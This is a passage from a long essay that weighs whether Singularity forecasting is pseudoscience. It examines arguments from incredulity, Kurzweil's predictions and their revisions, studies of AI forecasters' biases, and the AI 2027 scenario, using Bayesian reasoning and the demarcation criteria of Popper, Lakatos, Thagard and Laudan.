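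Kurzweil made bold predictions, many of which failed. A strategic expert would have avoided that, so the theorems do not suggest that he cheated. But they do show why a critic should ask for more than falsifiable statements, and the most practical way to get more is to compare two experts. Kurzweil and Modis disagree about when the growth of computing will level off. They could each publish probabilities for how many calculations a dollar will buy in 2030, 2035 and 2040, with the measure and the source of the prices fixed in advance. A reader would then take the probability each man gave to the correct range for each date, and multiply his three probabilities together. If Kurzweil's were 50%, 40% and 40% and Modis's were 30%, 20% and 10%, the products would be 0.08 and 0.006, and the evidence would favour Kurzweil by about 13 to 1.

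## Is disbelief a reason to reject the Singularity?

Nobody could score such a contest before 2030, and in the meantime many people judge the Singularity by whether they can believe in it. Kurzweil thinks much of the criticism he gets comes from plain disbelief. Disbelief is usually a poor argument, but it can count as evidence when the doubter knows the subject well enough. Several of the best-known doubters also gave reasons.

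### The bishop and the polar bears

An *argument from incredulity* concludes that a claim is false because the person arguing cannot imagine how it could be true. The biologist Richard Dawkins named it in "Good Design", a chapter of his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. He was answering Hugh Montefiore, the Bishop of Birmingham, who accepted evolution but did not believe that natural selection could explain its course. In one chapter by Montefiore, Dawkins counted 35 remarks that something was hard to understand or impossible to believe. For example, Montefiore could not see why polar bears had evolved white fur, since no animal hunts them. Dawkins replied that the bears hunt seals, and a seal that sees a dark bear coming across the snow will escape.

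To be deductively valid, the argument needs the premise "If this were true, I would be able to imagine how." On most technical subjects, that premise is false for nearly everyone. Dawkins thinks even the world's leading authority should hesitate to rely on it, because some mysteries took centuries to explain.

Dawkins also describes an expert who wrongly refused to believe that bats use sonar. In 1940 Donald Griffin and his colleague Robert Galambos told a conference of zoologists that bats find their way by sonar. One distinguished scientist was so indignant that he seized Galambos by the shoulders and shook him. Dawkins suggests that people find bat sonar incredible because they can't use sonar themselves. The mathematics of vision is just as hard, yet nobody doubts that small animals can see.

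### When failing to see a way is evidence

In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, the philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011) explains when failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there. If you search the snow around your cabin and find no bear tracks, you have some evidence that no bear has visited. You have none if you never looked, or if you know a friend has been covering up the tracks.

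The same reasoning applies to imagination. A doubter's failure to see how a claim could come true matters only if he would probably have seen a way had there been one. In terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(sees no way | claim true) / P(sees no way | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is close to 1, the doubter's opinion barely changes the odds that the claim is true. The table starts from a claim with a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4) and uses invented figures for three doubters.

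| Doubter | Sees no way, if the claim is true | Sees no way, if it is false | Ratio | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | 19.8% |
| Specialist, when known methods would be enough | 30% | 95% | 0.32 | 7.3% |
| Specialist, when it would take an undiscovered method | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 19.1% |

A lay reader would be baffled whether or not the claim was true, so his bafflement is almost no evidence against it. A specialist's doubt is strong evidence if the solution would have to use methods she knows, but very weak evidence if it would use a method nobody has discovered. The scientist who shook Galambos was in the second situation. He knew about animals, but sonar and radar were still military secrets.

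Additional doubters strengthen the case against the Singularity only if they think independently. Ten specialists who all learned the same methods from the same teachers may share a blind spot, in which case their doubt is hardly stronger evidence than that of one specialist.

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) reach a similar conclusion about the related fallacy of inferring that a claim is false because nobody has proved it. They find the textbook examples weak rather than unsound.

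### Zorpette and Shermer

The plainest example of disbelief about the Singularity is *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette's introduction to IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report on the subject. Zorpette asked why a mere journalist like himself should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people alive today will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong."

That sentence is an argument from incredulity, and a shaky one, because Zorpette also wrote that many smart people accept the Singularity in some form. But he went on to give reasons. He accused Kurzweil's camp of careless extrapolation and a poor grasp of neuroscience and physiology, and pointed out that they predicted the breakthroughs would come just in time to save them. Whether these criticisms are right doesn't depend on what "we all know".

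The sentence was also not about artificial intelligence. Zorpette thought a conscious machine was "a matter of time", but he doubted it would come within 25 years. That period ends in 2033, and there may still be no agreed test for consciousness by then. On medicine, the evidence so far supports him, since life expectancy has not accelerated as Kurzweil predicted.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, predicted in the January 2012 Scientific American column *In the Year 9595* that "we are centuries away from AI matching human intelligence". He called this an opinion and supported it by noting that scientists had mapped a roundworm's whole nervous system but still had no idea how the worm "thinks", and that nobody knew how a human brain produces conscious thought.

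Both facts were good reasons to doubt Kurzweil's plan, which was to build a mind soon by copying a brain. They were much weaker reasons to doubt that anyone would build one at all, because engineers might not need to understand the brain first. Shermer had ruled out only the methods he could foresee, and large language models were later developed with a different one, training on text.

Shermer's 2012 forecast of "centuries" now looks like a large mistake, and his reasons did not support it even then. Nearly fifteen years later, interrogators in short Turing tests often take a machine for the human, and people argue about whether AGI has already arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI at 2050, 38 years after his column, if it comes this century. Nobody has strictly refuted Shermer, since he could still say that no machine matches a person in every respect or knows that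 it has won a game.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil addressed disbelief in the "Response to Critics" chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, part of which appears as a 2005 extract in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. He called simple disbelief perhaps the "most candid criticism" of his views. His example was the chemist Richard Smalley, who had dismissed the idea of tiny robots working in the bloodstream as "silly". Kurzweil answered that scientists are properly cautious about their current work, so they tend not to think about what several more generations of technology could do. He added that today's technology would have seemed incredible a century ago.

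The point about caution is fair and would move Smalley from the second row of the table towards the third. The point about the past is weaker. Much of what has happened since 1905 would have seemed incredible then, but so would many things that have not, such as human hibernation. If most true predictions and most false ones sound incredible a century ahead, the fact that a prediction sounds incredible is not evidence for or against it.

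Kurzweil treated incredulity as only one kind of criticism, and the chapter answers thirteen others, on subjects from software to government regulation. But he suggested that incredulity drives many of the "furious attempts" to show that machines can never match people, which he compared to the resistance that Copernicus and Darwin met. The New Atlantis (2009) reported on a talk in which he again answered the argument from incredulity. The magazine agreed that the argument is weak, but complained that he was addressing common misconceptions instead of engaging his smartest critics.

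Kurzweil attributes disbelief in his predictions to what he calls the "intuitive linear" view. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, he argued that people expect change to continue at its present rate because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. Dawkins similarly explains disbelief in evolution by saying that people have no feeling for hundreds of millions of years.

This may well be true of many critics, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Someone who doubts a forecast because they always expect linear change will still be right when the change is linear. An exponential curve has done far better than a straight line for computing prices, but a straight line would have beaten Kurzweil's forecast for life expectancy. Dawkins could explain away disbelief in evolution because biologists had already established evolution on other evidence, and the Singularity does not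 yet have such evidence.

An example from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) shows how little a theory about how critics think helps with judging a particular forecast. People could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer in 2002, and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. Some enthusiasts expected this to be as fast as speech by 2020. If the rate had kept rising by the same amount every four years, it would have reached 173 bits a minute by then, or about 22 letters. If it had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, it would have reached about 1.4 million bits, or 180,000 letters. Neither the two measurements nor the theory is enough to determine which curve to use. Nordmann looked at how the method worked and objected that people had to concentrate hard to send each bit.

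### How boldness disarms doubt

Nordmann reverses Kurzweil's complaint. He writes that the Singularity's "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity", and he thinks the interesting question is how its advocates have got away with such incredible claims. He answers that experts are strict about extraordinary claims in their own fields but have to take other fields on trust. In a large project involving chip engineers, physiologists and economists, everyone hopes the others' parts will work, and nobody has much reason to object.

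Suppose a plan needs three breakthroughs, each in a different field. Each specialist gives the breakthrough in her own field a 30% chance and the other two 80% each, so all three put the plan's chance at 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 19%. If each specialist is right about her own field and the breakthroughs are independent, the real chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. Someone could check whether specialists are more optimistic about other fields than their own by asking them to rate every step of Kurzweil's forecast.

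Nordmann gives no such data. Even if he is right about why people believe in the Singularity, that doesn't show it is false. He also argues that technical progress has not sped up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics, and during those years child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less change. This is evidence, but it depends on which inventions come to mind. One reader commented that he had the same impression at first but dropped it while listing what had changed since 1957.

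The argument from incredulity can also be reversed: "I cannot see what would stop it, so it will happen." Kurzweil comes close to this when he argues that computing needs almost no matter or energy per bit, so we can "confidently predict" that its growth will continue through this century. His premise removes one obstacle, but a lack of money or demand, or the difficulty of research, could still stop that growth. Apollo 10's speed record stood for decades, although no law of physics ruled out a faster flight.

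The same test applies to a failure to think of an obstacle, which is good evidence that there is none only if the person would probably have thought of one had it existed. Sceptics also assume too readily that there are no obstacles. Zorpette, for example, went from the view that a machine *could* reproduce everything a brain does to the view that one eventually will.

### Extraordinary claims and the burden of proof

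The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The rule follows from how evidence changes odds. To reach even odds, someone who gives the Singularity one chance in a thousand needs evidence that is about a thousand times more likely if the Singularity is coming than if it isn't. Someone who starts at one chance in five needs evidence that is only four times more likely. Many modest pieces of evidence can be enough, because ten independent pieces that each double the odds together multiply them by 1,024.

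The disagreement is therefore largely about the *prior*, the probability a person starts with. The table gives three rough ways to choose one.

| Starting point | Prior |
|---|---|
| Farming and industry transformed human life, two such changes in about 11,000 years | Under 1% for any period of 40 years |
| Volunteers graded Kurzweil's statements about life 20 years ahead | 24% true or weakly true |
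| The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a chance that their panel will recognise AGI | Roughly 40% by 2050 |

None of these starting points is clearly the fair one. Counting past transformations ignores everything people know about computers. Kurzweil's statements included some easy ones, and many AI systems that met the panel's definition would still fall short of a Singularity. Critics who call the claim extraordinary have in effect chosen something like the 1%, and they should argue for that choice, as should defenders who start from expert opinion.

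Shermer offers one such argument when he invokes the Copernican principle, that we are not special, against anyone who predicts the greatest event in history for his own generation. This is a good reason to give such predictions a low initial probability. But somebody has to be alive when great events happen, and people in 1945 would have been wrong to dismiss the atomic bomb just because it had arrived in their lifetimes.

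A critic can also multiply the chances of the steps that a forecast requires. If Kurzweil's version needs five independent advances with a 70% chance each, the chance that all five happen is about 17%. Dawkins considers such calculations more respectable than bare disbelief, but warns that they are easy to get wrong. The clergyman Charles Raven had argued that the cuckoo's way of life needs several habits at once, each useless without the others, so the odds against it were astronomical. Dawkins replied that each habit could be useful by itself. A critic of the Singularity could make a similar mistake by considering only one route to it. If there were four independent routes with a 17% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 52%. Real routes would share many obstacles, so the true figure would be lower.

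The burden of proof falls on whoever makes the claim. Kurzweil has to argue for his date of 2045, and Thorstad thinks the defenders of an intelligence explosion have not yet met their burden. But Shermer's "centuries away" is also a forecast, so he had to argue for it too. A person who only declines to accept Kurzweil's date claims much less, and needs to show only that Kurzweil's reasons are inadequate.

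*When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) proves that the lack of a good argument for a claim can count against it, if true claims tend to have more good arguments behind them and people are more likely to find one when more exist. Eva and Hartmann also point out that the same reasoning works against the opposite claim. A critic who has found no good argument that the Singularity will happen should therefore also ask whether he has found a good argument that it won't, because considering only one side ignores part of the evidence.

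### The rapture of the geeks

Some critics ask why people *want* to believe in the Singularity. Horgan calls it "a kind of rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. Kurzweil's version does resemble the rapture, because he promises an escape from death at an approaching date, followed by a life that people today can hardly imagine. The comparison fits Good's argument for an intelligence explosion much less well, because Good promises none of this.

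The philosopher John Messerly (2016) answers in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* that people can long for something that turns out to be true. He adds that there is no evidence for religious immortality, whereas technological immortality at least depends on scientific possibilities, such as working out how the brain encodes thoughts. His first point is correct. The second shows that scientists could investigate the idea, but it gives no reason to expect success, let alone by 2045.

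A forecaster's motive affects how much we should trust his word. If a man who dreads death would predict a cure for it whether or not one was coming, his prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and we should ignore it. But his motive is no reason to ignore his charts and calculations, which are right or wrong whoever produced them. Critics have motives too, and Kurzweil says one of them is the wish to think that people are special.

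### Do forecasters expect to be saved just in time?

People can test one version of the complaint about motive. In a 1993 talk, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab compared the dates when people expected to upload their minds into computers with the years they would turn 70, and found that they matched. She did not keep her data, so the writer Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, collected predictions of the Singularity himself. In half the cases, the forecaster expected it before his own death, but only if Kelly generously assumed he would live to 100. Kelly proposed a "Maes-Garreau Law", named partly after the journalist Joel Garreau, that hopeful predictions about technology mostly fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

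Kelly's rule is much looser than Maes's finding. Kurzweil, born in 1948, predicts the Singularity for 2045, when he will be 97 if he lives that long. His date fits Kelly's rule but is 27 years too late to fit Maes's finding.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) ran the first careful test in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of these predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of that date. About nine would have done so by chance if the gaps between predicted year and death were spread evenly from thirty years before the death to thirty years after it.

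AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested the same collection another way. If people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, older forecasters should expect it much sooner than younger ones. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is close to zero. But AI Impacts adds that the law may still hold for uploading and the Singularity, which could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI could. The tests therefore found no sign of this bias among AI forecasters in general, but Kurzweil may still have it.

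Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. People had also suggested that forecasters choose such dates because they are near enough to make the work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecasters wrong during their careers. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

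Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but that result was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the researcher Katja Grace (2016) found that their spreadsheet had no column for experts. They had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so Kurzweil and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

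| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although some are small. People who worked on AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists choose that work or because people in the field knew more. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction but said that the paper's broader conclusion still held. Experts still disagreed widely, many of their predictions had already failed, and they had little chance to learn from feedback.

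These figures describe how people guessed before 2012, and they can't show whether today's forecasts are right. But because so many people have wrongly said "twenty years", there is reason to distrust the next person who says it without an argument. Kurzweil's dates don't fit the pattern, since he chose both at least thirty years ahead.

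## Do the people who predict the Singularity work as scientists do?

We learn little about a forecast from the forecaster's age or hopes, and more from how he responds when it fails. According to the philosopher Kirsten Walsh, whom Bárdos and Tuboly cite, Popper's criterion has two separate requirements. A theory must make falsifiable predictions, and its defenders must be willing to test those predictions and reject the theory if they fail. Because the second requirement concerns conduct, judging whether it is met takes a record of several years.

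Forecasters of the Singularity work too differently to be judged as a group. Kurzweil has kept his main dates even though the growth rates behind them have changed. Academics who study the intelligence explosion answer their critics in print and correct mistakes, but until recently they had almost nothing to measure. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, grades its own predictions and publishes changes to its dates, which is closer to normal scientific practice.

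### Does the theory predict anything new?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected in *Science and Pseudoscience* that good scientists often ignore Popper's second demand. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers knew that it couldn't properly explain the motion of the Moon, but they kept it anyway. Lakatos thought they were right. He proposed judging a whole *research programme*, a series of theories that share a hard core of ideas but differ in the assumptions around it. When a prediction fails, scientists protect the core and change an assumption.

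Under Lakatos's test, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is *progressive* if each new version predicts something that neither the old version nor any rival would lead us to expect, and some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if its followers only explain what everyone already knows, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos gave Marxism as an example of degeneration. Marx's followers had predicted that workers would become poorer, and when living standards rose instead, they devised a theory of imperialism to explain why.

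Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. Lakatos wrongly says Halley calculated the return to the minute. Halley expected the comet around the end of 1758, and a more laborious calculation by French astronomers still missed the date of its closest approach to the Sun by about a month. But even a rough date was a bold prediction, because Kepler had thought that comets travel in straight lines and never come back.

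The main weakness of Lakatos's test is that it sets no deadline, so it can show that a programme is degenerating but not when to abandon it. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who had correctly predicted Neptune, also explained the odd motion of Mercury by an unseen planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. The two proposals were equally reasonable when he made them. Copernicus's followers waited nearly three centuries, until 1838, for anyone to detect the slight shift in the stars that a moving Earth should cause. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and he thought it honest to stay with one as long as its defenders keep the record public.

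### Does the community face its problems?

In a 1978 paper on astrology, Paul Thagard shifted attention from the theory to the people who hold it. Under his definition, which Monton quotes, a theory is pseudoscientific if it has long made less progress than its rivals and still has many unsolved problems, and its community makes little attempt to solve those problems, does not compare the theory with others and is selective about evidence.

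McGill University's *How Astrology Escaped the Pull of Science* describes an example of this behaviour. After a test in which astrologers averaged one correct match each, their federation replied that astrology "works nonetheless". Thagard did not count astrology's unscientific origins against it, since chemistry grew out of alchemy. Nor did he object to its lack of a known mechanism, since the continents were drifting long before geologists could explain how. If he is right, Vinge's career as a novelist does not count against the Singularity.

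Monton has two objections to Thagard's definition. First, it counts a theory as pseudoscience only if there is a rival theory. Biorhythms, the idea that fixed cycles starting at birth govern our abilities, therefore didn't qualify, because nobody had a better theory of such cycles. Monton thinks the evidence against biorhythms and the conduct of their promoters should have been enough to call them pseudoscience. Second, suppose that 90% of a theory's supporters work hard on its problems, the rest are lazy, and a murderer kills all the hard workers at a conference. Under Thagard's definition, the theory would become a pseudoscience because of the murders.

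It is unclear who belongs to the community of people who predict the Singularity. Kurzweil's readers, the economists who model AI research and the people who run forecasting websites have little in common except their subject, so it would be unfair to judge any of these groups by the habits of another.

### Kurzweil's books, 2005 and 2024

Kurzweil has published on this subject for long enough to compare his earlier claims with his later ones.

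| Subject | 2001 to 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines | 2029 | 2029 |
| The Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
| What the law of accelerating returns covers | All technology and any true evolutionary process | Information technologies |
| Computing power per dollar | Growth rate itself keeps rising | Roughly steady exponential growth |
| Medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy each year | Within about ten years of 2001 | Early 2030s |

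Keeping to a predicted date can be a virtue, because it makes a failed prediction obvious. Kurzweil hasn't postponed his 2029 date as it has come closer. His 2045 date is harder to defend, because he based it on a growth curve that has since changed.

Kurzweil's 2001 formula implies that $1,000 will buy about 2 × 10^24 calculations a second in 2045. According to his own later data, it bought about 10^14 in 2023, and that amount had been growing by about 68% a year. At that rate, $1,000 won't buy what the formula gives for 2045 until about 2069. Kurzweil could reply that companies now spend far more on computing than he expected, or that a superhuman mind needs less of it than he thought. Either reply might justify keeping the 2045 date, but he would have to redo the calculation and explain why the new assumptions are better than the old ones. Otherwise he would be changing his assumptions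 just to protect his prediction, as Lakatos accused the Marxists of doing.

The law now covers only information technology, which excludes several cases that didn't fit it, such as the speed of travel. It also now predicts exponential rather than double exponential growth, in line with the data. Scientists often repair theories this way. By Lakatos's standard, though, these changes are a retreat, because the narrower law predicts less than the old one did and predicts nothing new. Kurzweil has also admitted few errors, even when he graded his own predictions.

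Kurzweil does earn credit under Lakatos's test for one important prediction, because Lakatos valued surprising predictions that succeed. In 1999 Kurzweil expected machines to match people within thirty years, when many well-informed people thought it would take far longer or never happen. Machines that strangers mistake for people in conversation have arrived within that period, contrary to what Kapor and Shermer expected. This would be better evidence for Kurzweil's theory if engineers had built these machines by copying the brain, as he said they would.

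Judged by Thagard's criteria, Kurzweil's record is mixed. He answers critics, including Modis and Kelly, which astrologers rarely do. But he is selective about evidence, and he has not replaced his law with Farmer and Lafond's rival method, which has made more progress and has tested margins of error.

### Replies in the same volume

Academics have handled disagreement better. In 2012 Eden and three other editors published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection in which short rebuttals follow the essays. Modis argued there that the Singularity cannot happen, and Vinge and Kurzweil replied to him. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a long analysis of the intelligence explosion in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and the journal later printed many responses to it, followed by his reply.

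The exchange has continued. In 2024, Thorstad attacked the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion. One reply gave up the most extreme scenarios, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out when automated research could overcome the diminishing returns he had emphasised. People on both sides are working on the same unsolved problem, as Thagard asked. They can now say what they disagree about, the strength of a feedback that economists can try to measure.

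They have also corrected mistakes, sometimes slowly. The error in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts stood for four years before Grace found it, but errors can also last for years in established sciences.

This literature does worse on Lakatos's test because it contains many arguments but very few successful predictions of anything surprising. Good's argument dates from 1965, so it is no longer new, but nobody could measure how much machines speed up AI research until machines were doing some of it. Lakatos said that critics should treat new programmes leniently because they may take decades to produce results, and here the evidence has only begun to arrive. The leniency should not last forever. If the measured feedback stays too weak for an explosion as machines take over more of the research, and defenders keep finding new reasons why that finding doesn't count,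 the programme will be degenerating.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

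In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario, AI 2027. Where it could compare numbers, progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that speed, the events predicted for the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. The project has also revised its dates in both directions. Near the end of 2025, a new version of its model put the full automation of programming a few years later than the old one had, and in April 2026 the project moved its dates earlier again.

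Changing a forecast is not an immunising move if the old forecast stays on the record as a miss. There is also a simple test of whether someone revises honestly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that machines will automate programming by 2030, and already expects to be saying 60% next month. She should say 60% now. In general,

probability today = average of the probabilities she expects to give later

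Her revisions should therefore not drift in a direction she could have foreseen. This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not to median dates, which can slip a little every year simply because the event hasn't happened yet. Kokotajlo's group has made too few revisions for this test to show much, but the revisions have not all gone in one direction.

The main technical criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes under the name titotal. It concerned the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. One version of the group's model assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the doubling before it. If the first doubling takes a time T, then *n* doublings take

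10T(1 − 0.9^n)

This never exceeds 10T, so the horizon becomes infinite by then. If T is 4.5 months and machines need 20 doublings to reach some target, they will reach it in about 40 months. If today's machines were a million times worse, they would need another 20 doublings, but they would still reach the target in about 44 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the extra 20 would take seven and a half years. Under the group's assumption, the performance of today's machines has hardly any effect on the date. Titotal also argued that the group had little evidence for the assumption.

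Eli Lifland, replying for the group, accepted some of the mistakes that titotal had found but defended the idea of faster-than-exponential growth. A machine that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such a machine, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point. This is a good reason to expect a speed-up eventually, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has started or that 10% is the right figure. The group later replaced the model.

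Few of Kurzweil's critics have led him to change a calculation. The group does well on Thagard's criteria because it states numbers, publishes its failures and responds to specific objections. But it grades its own predictions, as Kurzweil did, so an outside panel should repeat the grading. Lakatos would want to see some surprising predictions come true before he called the programme progressive. Events moving at two-thirds of the predicted speed are neither a clear success nor a clear failure for the scenario.

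### A checklist in use

Some critics prefer a list of warning signs to a single test. In *Science and Pseudoscience in Law Enforcement*, Lilienfeld and Landfield (2008) gave readers of police research ten such signs, or "probabilistic indicators". According to Debunking Denialism's 2013 summary of the same title, police forces had adopted doubtful methods such as graphology and lie detectors. A field can show some of the signs and still be a science, but each additional sign makes it more likely that the field is pseudoscience.

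A blogger applied the list to futurism in Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom*, a 2016 review of *Here Be Dragons* by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. The book discusses dangerous and far-reaching technologies. The reviewer concluded that several of its topics were "almost certainly pseudoscience":

- freezing the dead in order to revive them later (cryonics)
- uploading a mind to a computer
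- surviving a teleporter that destroys the original body
- factories of self-replicating nanobots
- the *doomsday argument*, which estimates how many people will ever live from the number born so far

He could not decide about artificial general intelligence, and expected it to remain in the "borderlands" for quite some time.

The next table summarises his verdicts and then checks whether particle physics, an accepted science, shows the same signs.

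| Warning sign | The reviewer on the book's topics | Particle physics |
|---|---|---|
| Irrefutable claims and ad hoc defences | Common | Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to save the conservation of energy, and doubted that anyone could detect it |
| Little interest in peer review | Common | No |
| No self-correction | The doomsday argument, still in use after thirty years | String theory, still without experimental confirmation after several decades |
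| Anecdotes as evidence | Rare | No |
| Extraordinary claims without matching evidence | Common | Sometimes, as with extra dimensions |
| Appeals to tradition | Rare | No |
| Shifting the burden of proof | Common | Rare |
| Poor connection with other sciences | Severe | No |
| Obscure technical language | Severe | Quarks have "colour", "charm" and "strangeness" |

Particle physics shows at least four of the nine warning signs to some degree. Pauli proposed the neutrino to rescue the theory, and he turned out to be right when physicists detected it in 1956. Peer review and connection with other sciences separate the two columns much better than strange vocabulary does. Even peer review isn't an infallible test, since Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, without submitting his proof to a journal.

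Several of the reviewer's own verdicts are also weak. He calls cryonics unfalsifiable because someone might always find a way to revive frozen people later. But any claim that something will be possible some day is unfalsifiable in this way, as is the claim that there is life on other planets. He also calls uploading unfalsifiable, yet he argues that neuroscience has shown it to be impossible, which would mean it had been falsified. Neuroscience shows that minds depend on brains, but it doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether an exact copy of someone's mind would be the same person.

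The reviewer's example of a failure to correct errors, the doomsday argument, is especially odd, because he points out that Häggström, whose book he is reviewing, also thinks the argument is seriously flawed. If Häggström rejects it, his book is evidence that people in the field do criticise each other. The reviewer's only example of an appeal to tradition is that Häggström cites the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume on whether facts can imply values. Philosophers cite Hume because they find his argument good, and they would do so if he had written it last year.

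His complaints about peer review were fairer. In 2016 most writing on these subjects appeared on blogs, in books or in papers that institutes published themselves. The only contribution to *Nature* that he found was half a page long. More recent journal articles on the intelligence explosion partly answer his complaints, but not as they apply to cryonics.

Lilienfeld and Landfield's signs include the absence of safeguards against confirmation bias, which is the tendency to notice evidence that supports one's own view. The reviewer left this sign out, though it is probably the most useful one for judging forecasters. Kurzweil interpreted and graded his own predictions. The editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* asked opponents to reply. The AI Futures Project fixed many of its numbers in advance, which left less room for interpretation, but the forecasters also graded their own predictions.

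### Counting the signs

Adding up warning signs of pseudoscience can overstate the evidence. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of pseudosciences and 20% of sciences. Finding it multiplies the odds of pseudoscience by three, and finding three such signs multiplies them by 27 if they are independent. But if the three signs have a common cause, they may provide little more evidence than one. Any study of the distant future will have few experiments, some startling conclusions and claims that nobody can test yet. A critic who counts these as three separate signs is mostly counting the same fact three times, which is that the subject is the future.

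Finding the real percentages would require applying the list to a large sample of fields, preferably with graders who don't know which field they are judging. In 1964 Fred Gruenberger tried to make such judgements more exact by giving points for features such as controlled experiments and open-mindedness, but he still had to choose how many points each feature was worth. Bárdos and Tuboly describe a similar list of ten features, and note that if a field needed at least seven of them to count as a science, there would be 176 ways to qualify. Two fields could both qualify with only four features in common.

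A checklist can also miss real pseudosciences, because people who want to look scientific can learn which features are on it. The historian Naomi Oreskes found that homeopaths, creationists and climate change deniers have their own journals, conferences and textbooks. The parapsychologist Joseph Banks Rhine, who looked for telepathy in the 1930s, used strict experimental procedures and complex statistics.

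Lilienfeld made modest claims for such lists. In a teaching column for the Association for Psychological Science, he wrote that the differences between science and pseudoscience are not clear-cut, but are not arbitrary either. A list can provide questions to ask about a field, but we can't use it to judge whether the field's claims are true. The 2016 reviewer was most careful when he declined to make that judgment about artificial general intelligence. Geologists ridiculed continental drift for decades before accepting it in the 1960s, while cold fusion is still rejected, and nobody could have used a checklist to predict those outcomes.

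### Is "pseudoscience" only an insult?

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that people should stop looking for a boundary between science and pseudoscience. In 1983 he reviewed attempts to define science from Aristotle onwards and found that none had won general agreement. He argued that the sciences are too varied to share a feature that everything else lacks. Falsifiability is too broad a test, since it would admit claims like Wilhelm Reich's that his orgone box healed people with a universal life energy. Anyone can test that claim by sitting in a box and seeing whether they get better. Laudan concluded that words such as "pseudoscience" are "hollow phrases which do only emotive work for us", and that critics should discuss the evidence instead.

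He agreed with the Arkansas judge that schools shouldn't teach creationism as science, but he objected to its claims because they are false, not because nobody could test them. Monton gives a similar example. If Alice says she has achieved cold fusion and Bob calls her work pseudoscience, they could spend all day arguing over the word when they should be examining her results.

Massimo Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry replied in *Philosophy of Pseudoscience*, a 2013 collection they edited. Pigliucci agreed that no single feature defines science, but denied that this makes the word meaningless. Wittgenstein had pointed out that chess, football and patience share no single feature, yet we can still tell games from other things. Pigliucci suggested placing fields on a map, with empirical knowledge on one axis and theoretical understanding on the other. Evolutionary biology is high on both, string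 theory is high on theory but low on evidence, and astrology is low on both.

Pigliucci has called Kurzweil a crank, but his map classifies ideas by their theory and evidence and doesn't cover a person's conduct. The intelligence explosion belongs somewhere near string theory on that map, with less mathematics and better prospects of a test, because researchers now have a clear growth model and a few rough measurements. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has a weaker theory and much more data, all of it from computing.

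Boudry separates two questions that Laudan treats as one. The first is where science ends and other subjects, such as mathematics and philosophy, begin. That boundary may be hopelessly blurred, and it matters little. The second is whether a doctrine deserves the trust its defenders ask for. Boudry thinks we can often answer the second question without defining science, because people use much the same tricks to make weak doctrines look strong. They borrow technical terms, claim that the establishment is persecuting them and explain away every failure.

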